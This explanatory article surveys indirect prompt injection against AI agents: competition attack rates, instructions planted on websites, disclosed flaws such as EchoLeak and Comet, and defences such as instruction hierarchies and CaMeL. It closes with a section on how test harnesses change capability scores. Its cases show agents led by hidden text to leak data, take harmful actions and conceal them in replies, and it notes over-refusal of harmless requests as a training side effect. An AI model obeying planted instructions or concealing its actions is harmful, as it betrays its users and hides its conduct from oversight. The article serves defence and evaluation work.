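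Another difficulty is that a model should sometimes follow instructions in a document. Coding agents are supposed to follow a project's AGENTS.md file, and a user may ask an assistant to carry out the steps in a colleague's email. A model that ignored every command in fetched text would fail at these tasks. Databases don't have this problem, because legitimate users don't need the data they enter, such as a surname, to be executed as a command.

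David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". His argument is about guarantees, so it allows for large improvements in practice. Training can make successful prompt injections rare, but a low success rate in tests doesn't guarantee that the next attack will fail, whereas a parameterised query blocks SQL injection by design, whatever the input.

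### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models followed hidden instructions in a public competition. The security company Gray Swan ran the three-week event, called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with $40,000 in prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and some of those developers had models tested. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time.

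The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools such as email or shopping, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. To succeed, the attack must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

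An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent also concealed the harmful action. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a model judged whether the final reply revealed it. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only the reply, although many products also show a log of the agent's actions.

The table shows the two conditions separately for four models. For the Claude models, the middle column is approximate because it is the first figure divided by the last.

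| Model | Successful attempts | Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action | Share of those that also passed the check on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | about 2% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | about 3% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | about 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 16% | 53% |

Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5 and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 13 models. Gemini's rate was 17 times that of Opus, but it took the harmful action only about eight times as often. The rest of the gap arose because Opus's replies more often contained some sign of what had happened. Such a sign is useful if the user can still undo the action, but it doesn't help much once a payment or a private file has been sent.

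Participants successfully attacked every model. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

Overall, attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. The pattern differed between models, and Gemini's rate for computer use was 16.2%, nearly double its rate with tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have been harder to attack because they came from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training.

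The study calls its results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess both. The planted text was also certain to reach the model, so P(fetched) was 1. However, the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, and a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better. The competition also excluded multi-turn attacks.

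The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models, which suggests that different developers' models share some weaknesses.

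General ability doesn't reliably protect a model from these attacks. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer's training methods seem to matter more.

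### Newer models

Developers now report prompt injection results in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in OpenAI's own automated tests. The figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

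| Model | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |

Indirect attacks succeeded much more often than direct ones against all three models. One likely reason is that a direct attack comes from a part of the context that the model can identify as the user's and can be trained to rank below the developer's instructions. With fetched content, the model has to work out whether a sentence belongs to the task.

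GPT-6 Astra's indirect rate was about an eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. That may overstate its security, because OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models and to run these tests. A test by Gray Swan is better evidence. It used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. That chance was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. The 8.5% isn't comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's identical rate in the earlier competition, which was for single attempts, many of them by beginners.

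OpenAI also built a test in which an agent with a browsing task comes across a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol interacted with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra interacted with it in 27% of runs and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the figures don't estimate how often it happens in normal use.

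Anthropic's models have improved too. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had got the best result up to then on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

A single attack success rate can hide large differences between settings. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, with up to 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. A company choosing a model should therefore look for results from an environment like its own.

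### Instructions already on the web

Ordinary websites already contain instructions for AI models, many of them written by site owners trying to keep AI systems away. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases, then checked the matches to exclude articles and tutorials about such instructions. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found more using two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

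These figures are minimums because the search missed instructions in other languages, in images or in unusual wording, as well as pages that show the instruction only to AI visitors. It also couldn't cover private inboxes or most social media, where attackers can target specific people.

About 78% of the instructions were in content from the site's operator. The rest were mostly in material the site hosts for others, such as job advertisements, with a few in users' comments. The table shows their apparent purposes. Some instructions had more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

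| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 |
| Restricting the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replacing the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but some of it is probably defensive. A site owner who makes a scraper (a program that copies web pages in bulk) produce junk may just want the scraping to stop. Attempts to steal information were very rare. The promotional group includes 48 attempts to favour a job candidate. David C also describes this trick, in which an applicant hides text in a CV for the employer's screening model to read.

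About 87% of the instructions were invisible to people viewing the pages. Most of these were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Many of the other hidden ones were in text too small or too faint to read.

To test whether the instructions work, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different ones. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. When models received the page reduced to plain text, they followed the instruction 3.9% of the time on average, and small models did so 8% of the time. The rate was 1.1% when models received either the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% when they received the complete server response.

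The structure seems to help because it shows that a sentence was hidden or part of a comment, information that plain text loses. But some of the low rates are also due to failed runs. The HTML was too long for some models, and 20% of the HTML runs failed, as did 26% of the runs with the complete response. The snapshot is better evidence that structure helps, because only 3.5% of its runs failed and its compliance rate was still 1.1%. The 3.9% rate for plain text may also understate the risk, because converting a page to text normally removes its headers and comments, so in some of those runs the model probably never received the instruction.

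In six runs, a model warned about the planted instructions but followed them anyway. Commercial models flagged the instructions in 25% of runs and followed them in only 0.6%.

These rates are for mostly crude text that nobody had tailored to a particular model. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and about two thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an instruction then. The competition's participants, by contrast, could see a model's response and try again, so their results better show what a determined attacker can do, while the web study better shows what an agent encounters while browsing. Agents could encounter more of these instructions in future, since Google reported a 32% rise in malicious instructions on the web between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Khodayari and colleagues.

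### Flaws in real products

Researchers have found serious versions of this problem in widely used products. EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering one of the employee's questions, the instructions could make it send confidential material from its context to the outsider. Cross notes that the victim didn't have to click a link or do anything else. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said the flaw had not affected any customers.

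In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave described a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. They showed that when a user asked Comet to summarize a forum page, a comment on that page could make its assistant find a one-time login code in the user's email and post it publicly. Perplexity issued a fix, but Brave found it incomplete and, after publishing its findings, reported that the problem still wasn't fully solved.

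A third case, which Aikido Security published in December 2025, involved coding agents that automatically process bug reports and proposed changes on GitHub. Anyone can submit a bug report to a public project, but some of these agents had credentials that let them change the project or read its secret keys. Google's Gemini CLI project was among those affected, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of hearing about it.

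Security researchers demonstrated all three flaws, so these cases show what attackers could have done but not how often real attacks happened. In each case, text from a stranger reached a model that was using someone else's access.

### How access determines the damage

A planted sentence can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the agent can do. David C advises developers to assume that the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Greshake and colleagues listed many of the possible harms in 2023, when few agents with such tools existed.

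| What the agent can do | What a planted instruction can cause |
|---|---|
| Read a page and summarise it | A false or one-sided summary, or a link to a scam |
| Read private files and send data out | Theft of emails, documents or passwords |
| Edit files, make payments or approve requests | Deleted data, unwanted purchases or a security hole in a program |
| Save notes for later sessions | Effects that continue after the planted page has gone |
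| Read and send messages | Copies of the instruction in other people's inboxes |

The last row describes a worm, a program that spreads from one victim to the next. An email assistant could spread one by reading a planted instruction and sending it to the user's contacts, whose assistants would then read it.

Hidden instructions can make an agent steal data only if the agent has access to private information, reads content from outsiders and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but not every kind of harm. For example, hidden instructions could still make an agent with no private data and no way to send messages delete a project's files.

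AI browsers often have all three abilities. An ordinary browser generally stops one website from reading what a user sees on another, but an agent that works in a logged-in browser can read a page on one site and then act on any other. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection could make such an agent extract its user's emails, steal personal data or access passwords.

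Even a low success rate can matter when an agent reads a lot of outside content. Suppose a company's assistant handles 100,000 emails from outsiders each month, one in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, and the model obeys 0.5% of those. The expected number of successful attacks is:

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.5 per month

That is six a year. A model ten times as resistant would cut that to about one every 20 months. If the assistant can only write summaries, six misleading ones a year may be tolerable. If it can also pay invoices, a single successful attack could cost more than the assistant saves. Giving an assistant more access can also make attacks more frequent, because attackers have more to gain from one that can move money.

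## Defences against planted documents and hidden instructions

A defence can keep planted text away from the model, help the model recognise it, train the model to ignore it, or limit the harm if the text still influences the model. Most defences only make attacks less likely to succeed, but a few rule out a particular kind of harm, usually by removing one of the system's capabilities.

### Controlling what the search returns

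Provenance is a record of where a document came from and who wrote it. A retriever can use it to exclude documents by unknown authors or rank them lower. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes RAGRank, a method that adds a source's authority to its search score. This suits a company that knows who can write to its files. On the open web, it also lowers the ranking of accurate pages from new or obscure sites. False material can also gain authority when trusted sites cite it, as when Wikipedia contributors cited the Pravda network.

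Checking permissions at query time protects against leaks. The software looks up who is asking and searches only the text that person may read. A model can't reveal a file that never enters its context, so the protection is guaranteed as long as the permissions are correct and the model hasn't already stored the file's contents elsewhere. Each search requires an extra lookup. The check doesn't protect against a false document that the user is allowed to read.

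### Answering from each document separately

Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved documents in one context, so one planted document can affect the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which runs the model on each document separately and then combines the answers, so that a planted document can corrupt only the answer generated from it.

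For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose a system retrieves ten documents and two of them are planted. Among the eight genuine ones, let w be the number of votes for the right answer and r the number for the most popular wrong answer. The attacker can add at most two votes to a wrong answer, so the right answer is certain to win if:

w − r > 2

With k′ planted documents, the lead must be greater than k′. The table shows some cases in which both planted documents support the most popular wrong answer.

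| Genuine documents for the right answer | Genuine documents for the wrong answer | Genuine documents with no answer | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 to 2 | Right answer wins |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 to 2 | Right answer wins |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 to 2 | Tie |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 to 4 | Tie |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 to 4 | Wrong answer wins |

Genuine documents can support a wrong answer if they are out of date or about the wrong year or place. Voting therefore works best for questions that many sources answer consistently, and worst in data voids, where there are few genuine pages to outvote the planted ones. It would not have helped in the *PoisonedRAG* tests when all five retrieved texts were planted.

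Written answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same vote. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and has the model write a final answer using only the common ones. By default, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers or in at least three, whichever is fewer. With ten answers the threshold is two, so two planted documents that support the same false keyword can get it accepted. A higher threshold would keep it out but discard more correct keywords.

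Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, which is the share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the planted text contains. With one planted passage out of ten, certified accuracy was 69–71% for multiple-choice questions and 26–38% for short written answers. With five, the guarantee no longer held. In actual attacks on two models with 7 billion weights, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate from 37–100% to at most 15%. Accuracy without an attack barely changed on most of the question-answering tests, but answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

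The models tested are old and small, but the voting rule doesn't depend on the model. A bigger drawback is that the model can't combine facts from different documents, the main advantage of putting them in one context. The experiments covered only questions that don't require combining facts. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting harder questions into parts and voting on each part.

### Marking outside text

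Spotlighting changes outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three forms: putting markers around the text, inserting a marker throughout it, and encoding it. In the simplest form, as *RAISED* (2026) explains, the harness places two symbols around every tool result, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions between them. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's task after each tool result, which makes the context longer.

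These methods need no training and work with any model, but they can't guarantee protection, because the model interprets the markers as it does any other tokens. *PARSE* (2026), which studies agents for professional work, notes that spotlighting works against obvious commands but doesn't help when a planted instruction reads like a normal part of the document.

Google tested a defence that inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by disrupting how planted phrases split into tokens. Fewer successful attacks therefore don't show that the model used the markers to distinguish data from instructions.

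### Screening it with detectors

A detector is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. David C advises against detectors that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in too many ways to list.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that more sophisticated detectors also usually miss fully developed attacks, which now resemble the tricks that fraudsters use on people. Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025, an email that looked like routine office administration and worked 50% of the time in testing. To catch it, a detector would have to recognise that the request was false, and it often lacks the context to do so.

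False alarms are the main drawback. In the earlier example, an assistant reads 100,000 emails a month, 100 of them with hidden instructions. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 90 attacks and 999 harmless emails, so only about one flagged email in twelve would be an attack.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both marking and detection as heuristics that can't give firm guarantees. Research from 2025, which Dziemian and colleagues cite, found that defences reported to stop nearly all attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them.

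### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to give some parts of its context more authority than others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked the developer's system prompt first, the user's messages second and tool results third. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted the developer's aims, such as a request to answer in Spanish, and to ignore those that didn't, or refuse if it couldn't continue.

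Protection against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safety training, improved by over 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. As a side effect, the model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

OpenAI has since refined the method. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the hierarchy as a way of narrowing down the acceptable answers. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the set that would satisfy the instructions of role i, taking the roles in order of rank: system, developer, user, tool. Then:

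Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answers remain, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

For example, if the system prompt requires an answer in a strict data format and the user asks for the word "kiwi" to be included, the model should do both. If a web page then contains an instruction to answer in ordinary prose, the model should ignore it because it conflicts with the required format.

Taken literally, a rule to ignore instructions that conflict with the user's request doesn't block every planted instruction. If the user asks for a summary and a planted instruction says to forward an email, the two don't conflict, because an agent can do both. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by training the model to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results. But an agent trained this way could also ignore legitimate instructions in a project's AGENTS.md file.

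Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that software could grade, while another model kept writing new attacks against it. After training, the model obeyed the higher-ranked instruction in an average of 94.1% of cases across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. When people adapted their attacks to the model, it did so in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8%, but still failed in about one case in eight. Its science and mathematics scores held up, but its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

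*SecAlign* (2024) gives a model an input containing a planted instruction and two possible answers, one to the real request and one to the planted instruction, and trains it to prefer the first. Software can generate these examples without human labelling. With Llama-3-8B, the strongest attack in the tests succeeded 8% of the time, whereas an attack of this kind had succeeded more than half the time against an earlier training method.

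*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) applied an improved version to a model with 70 billion weights. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-type tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time instead of 14.7%. The model also completed more tasks, and it lost at most 2 points on any of four tests of general ability. But participants in Gray Swan's competition successfully attacked this model too.

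OpenAI repeats this kind of training as it finds new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked and releases the new version to users.

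Training is probably the most convenient defence for users, who get it without changing anything. But it gives up the main advantage of prompting and retrieval, that they need no training. A company that rents a commercial model also depends on the vendor for this training and must retest whenever the model changes.

### Planning before reading

Companies that can't retrain a model can still control the software around it. Simon Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern splits an agent into two models. One plans the work and never reads outside text, while the other reads outside text but can't call tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed this pattern into CaMeL, which also tracks where each piece of data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends CaMeL for companies without access to a model's weights.

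Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program: get the messages, extract Bob's address, send the text.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the messages without showing them to the planning model.
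3. The reading model finds an address in the messages and returns it.
4. The software labels the address with its source and with who may see it. Before sending anything, it checks these labels against the security policy.

A hidden instruction in the channel can't add a step to the program, so it can't make the agent delete files or read another mailbox. It can still make the reading model return the wrong address. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would stop the agent from using that address, but it would also block the legitimate task, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel.

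In practice, this conflict greatly reduces the number of tasks a system completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 18 of 48 task runs, about half as many as without the checks. When the developers of TypeGuard, a similar system, ran it on a workplace chat test, it completed 15 of 21 tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

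CaMeL keeps much of its protection without the checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that a normal plan for the task wouldn't contain. In the other 47, the plan already included something the attacker could use. Even in those cases, CaMeL without its checks resisted 138 of 141 attacks with one of the models. The checks stopped the last few attacks but made many tasks impossible. That trade-off may be worthwhile for bank transfers but probably isn't for sorting a calendar.

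Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, which lets a plan explicitly mark a piece of outside data as trusted. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking the source of the data can't solve this, because the user has asked the agent to follow the instructions in the file.

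Planning first also doesn't suit tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the planning model would then have to see the untrusted text, which removes the guarantee. An agent asked to carry out the steps in a colleague's email has this problem.

The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL without extra policies. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction planted in the database could therefore make the messaging agent email private data to an outsider.

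Their fix sends instructions and data between agents separately. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. Despite the 0.2% result, the researchers had already built an attack that worked when each agent ran CaMeL. The fix made agents complete fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

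Partial versions of these designs may achieve very little. *INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified controls based on CaMeL and on Progent, a system that restricts an agent's privileges. Neither clearly reduced attacks, and on three of four models the Progent version cut task completion by 64–75%. These results apply only to the study's own adaptations, so they aren't evidence against the full systems. However, Garby and colleagues found flaws in the full version of CaMeL that let private data escape its tracking.

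### Limiting which powers an agent combines

A developer can also leave the agent's design alone and reduce its access. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without supervision have no more than two of these three powers in a session:

- reading untrustworthy content
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

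The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" but covers more than data theft, because it counts changing things as well as sending data out. The table shows Meta's examples of how to apply it.

| Agent | Powers it keeps | How the developer limits the third |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Reads the web, uses private data | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent opens only addresses from trusted sources |
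| Web researcher | Reads the web, sends requests to any site | The browser has no logged-in accounts, and the agent gets little private data |
| Internal coding agent | Uses company systems, changes them | The agent reads only material filtered by author |

An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

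The rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks. But many useful agents, including most email assistants, need all three powers. The rule also doesn't prevent false answers, as Meta acknowledges.

David C recommends a related rule, also from Willison, that an agent reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant that opens a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool the stranger couldn't use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid login doesn't determine which actions an agent may take, so companies should check on whose behalf it is acting.

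Narrower limits can keep an agent more useful. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps the refunds they can give because it expects some customers to lie. ChatGPT has a control called Safe Url that checks whether a link would send information from the conversation to a third party. If it would, the control either blocks the link or shows the user the information and asks for permission.

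### Asking the user

When an agent needs all three powers, the usual defence is to require human confirmation. OpenAI's browser agent asks the user before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In principle, this stops any action that the user recognises as harmful.

People get used to approving requests. If an agent asked for confirmation 5,000 times a month and six requests a year came from an attack, the user would see about 10,000 proper requests for every harmful one. Meta lists users blindly confirming a warning as one way its own rule can fail. Checking afterwards is also hard because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, logs of an agent's actions are often too long for people to inspect.

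Asking the user to confirm an action works better if the requests are rare and show exactly what will happen, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* therefore argues for measuring how much an agent can do without asking, as well as how many tasks it completes. An agent that completes every task but asks for approval at each step has mostly shifted the security problem to its user.

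### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

Developers and security agencies largely agree that no current model is immune to prompt injection. Meta called it "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" in October 2025, and OpenAI wrote that December that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". They disagree more about how much risk is acceptable.

David C is more cautious, saying that developers can reduce the risk but may never remove it. He therefore mainly emphasises safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He also recommends logging tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones may give a warning. He suggests that a language model may be a bad choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

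OpenAI is more optimistic, arguing that continual training and several layers of protection can make attacks rare and difficult. It compares prompt injection to fraud, which societies manage without eliminating it. It wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. It also expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will resist manipulation better than a person, although using such a model may not always be practical or affordable.

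The comparison with a colleague is reasonable, since companies already let fallible people read emails and pay invoices. Recent drops in attack rates, such as GPT-6 Astra's, also support OpenAI's view. But an attacker usually has to fool each employee separately, while every copy of a model has the same weights. An attacker who finds an instruction that works reliably can therefore use it against thousands of customers before the developer responds.

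How much layered defences help also depends on whether they fail independently. If a model follows 0.5% of hidden instructions and a detector misses 10%, the combined rate is 0.05% if the failures are independent. But if the detector misses the same well-disguised instructions that the model follows, the rate stays at 0.5%. A fixed spending limit or a withheld permission works in both cases, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

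David C therefore has the stronger argument for agents that can cause serious or irreversible harm, such as those that move large sums or manage critical systems. OpenAI's approach is reasonable for tasks where mistakes are small and easy to undo, and better models will probably make it suitable for more tasks.

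## Testing capabilities that depend on prompts and tools

Developers test new models partly to find out whether they could help someone do something dangerous. Every such test runs the model with a particular prompt, set of tools and harness, so the score describes the whole combination. Suppose S(θ, h) is the score of weights θ in set-up h, and the testers used set-up h₀. Then:

elicitation gap = [max over h of S(θ, h)] − S(θ, h₀)

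A model's maximum capability is the best it can do with any set-up that someone with a given budget could build. Nobody can try every set-up, so a test score only gives a lower bound on that maximum. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The gap between the score and the maximum also depends on whose budget counts, since a company that spends months on a harness will usually get more from a model than a tester with a week.

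### The same weights at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

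ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail on the same gap in an earlier model. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, and it replaces older material with a summary when the conversation gets long (compaction). ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

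| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

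The model scored higher with the adapter at the lowest reasoning effort than without it at the highest. A tester who saw 17.5% and suspected weak elicitation might have turned the reasoning effort up to the maximum, reached 62.7% and concluded that this was the model's limit. Running the model with the adapter also cost less at every level, so the low scores didn't come from saving money.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a harness can lower a model's score this much. In July 2026, the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised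 the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex already used both settings, so the official score understated the capability available to paying customers.

The weights still matter a great deal. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, because Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%. But the gap between Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness and Astra's 99.9% in OpenAI's test overstates the effect of the new weights, because part of it comes from the change of harness.

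### Which set-up is the right one

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare developers' models under the same conditions. Those conditions can still favour some models over others. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not a harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he also accepts different settings for different providers if the report states the settings and the cost.

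Published scores often leave out the harness. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one figure per model and doesn't name the harness used. GPT-6's entry of 99.95% matches its score with the adapter, but readers would have to learn that elsewhere. The comparison in The Decoder's title has another flaw, because OpenAI's 38.3% is for the public games while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% is its leaderboard score. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol itself scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard, so the public games were probably easier.

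Chollet's rule makes sense for comparing models, but a safety tester needs to know the highest score that a realistic user could reach, including with custom tools, because someone who wants to misuse a model can build a harness specifically for that purpose.

An agent with a custom harness can score well on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition, using a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when the context fills up. The model isn't trained on the test games. However, after six hours, one of the selected entries switched to weights improved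 by reinforcement learning, and Frieder attributes the results to many design choices together, so the score doesn't show how much the files contributed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another team won the competition with 72.56%.

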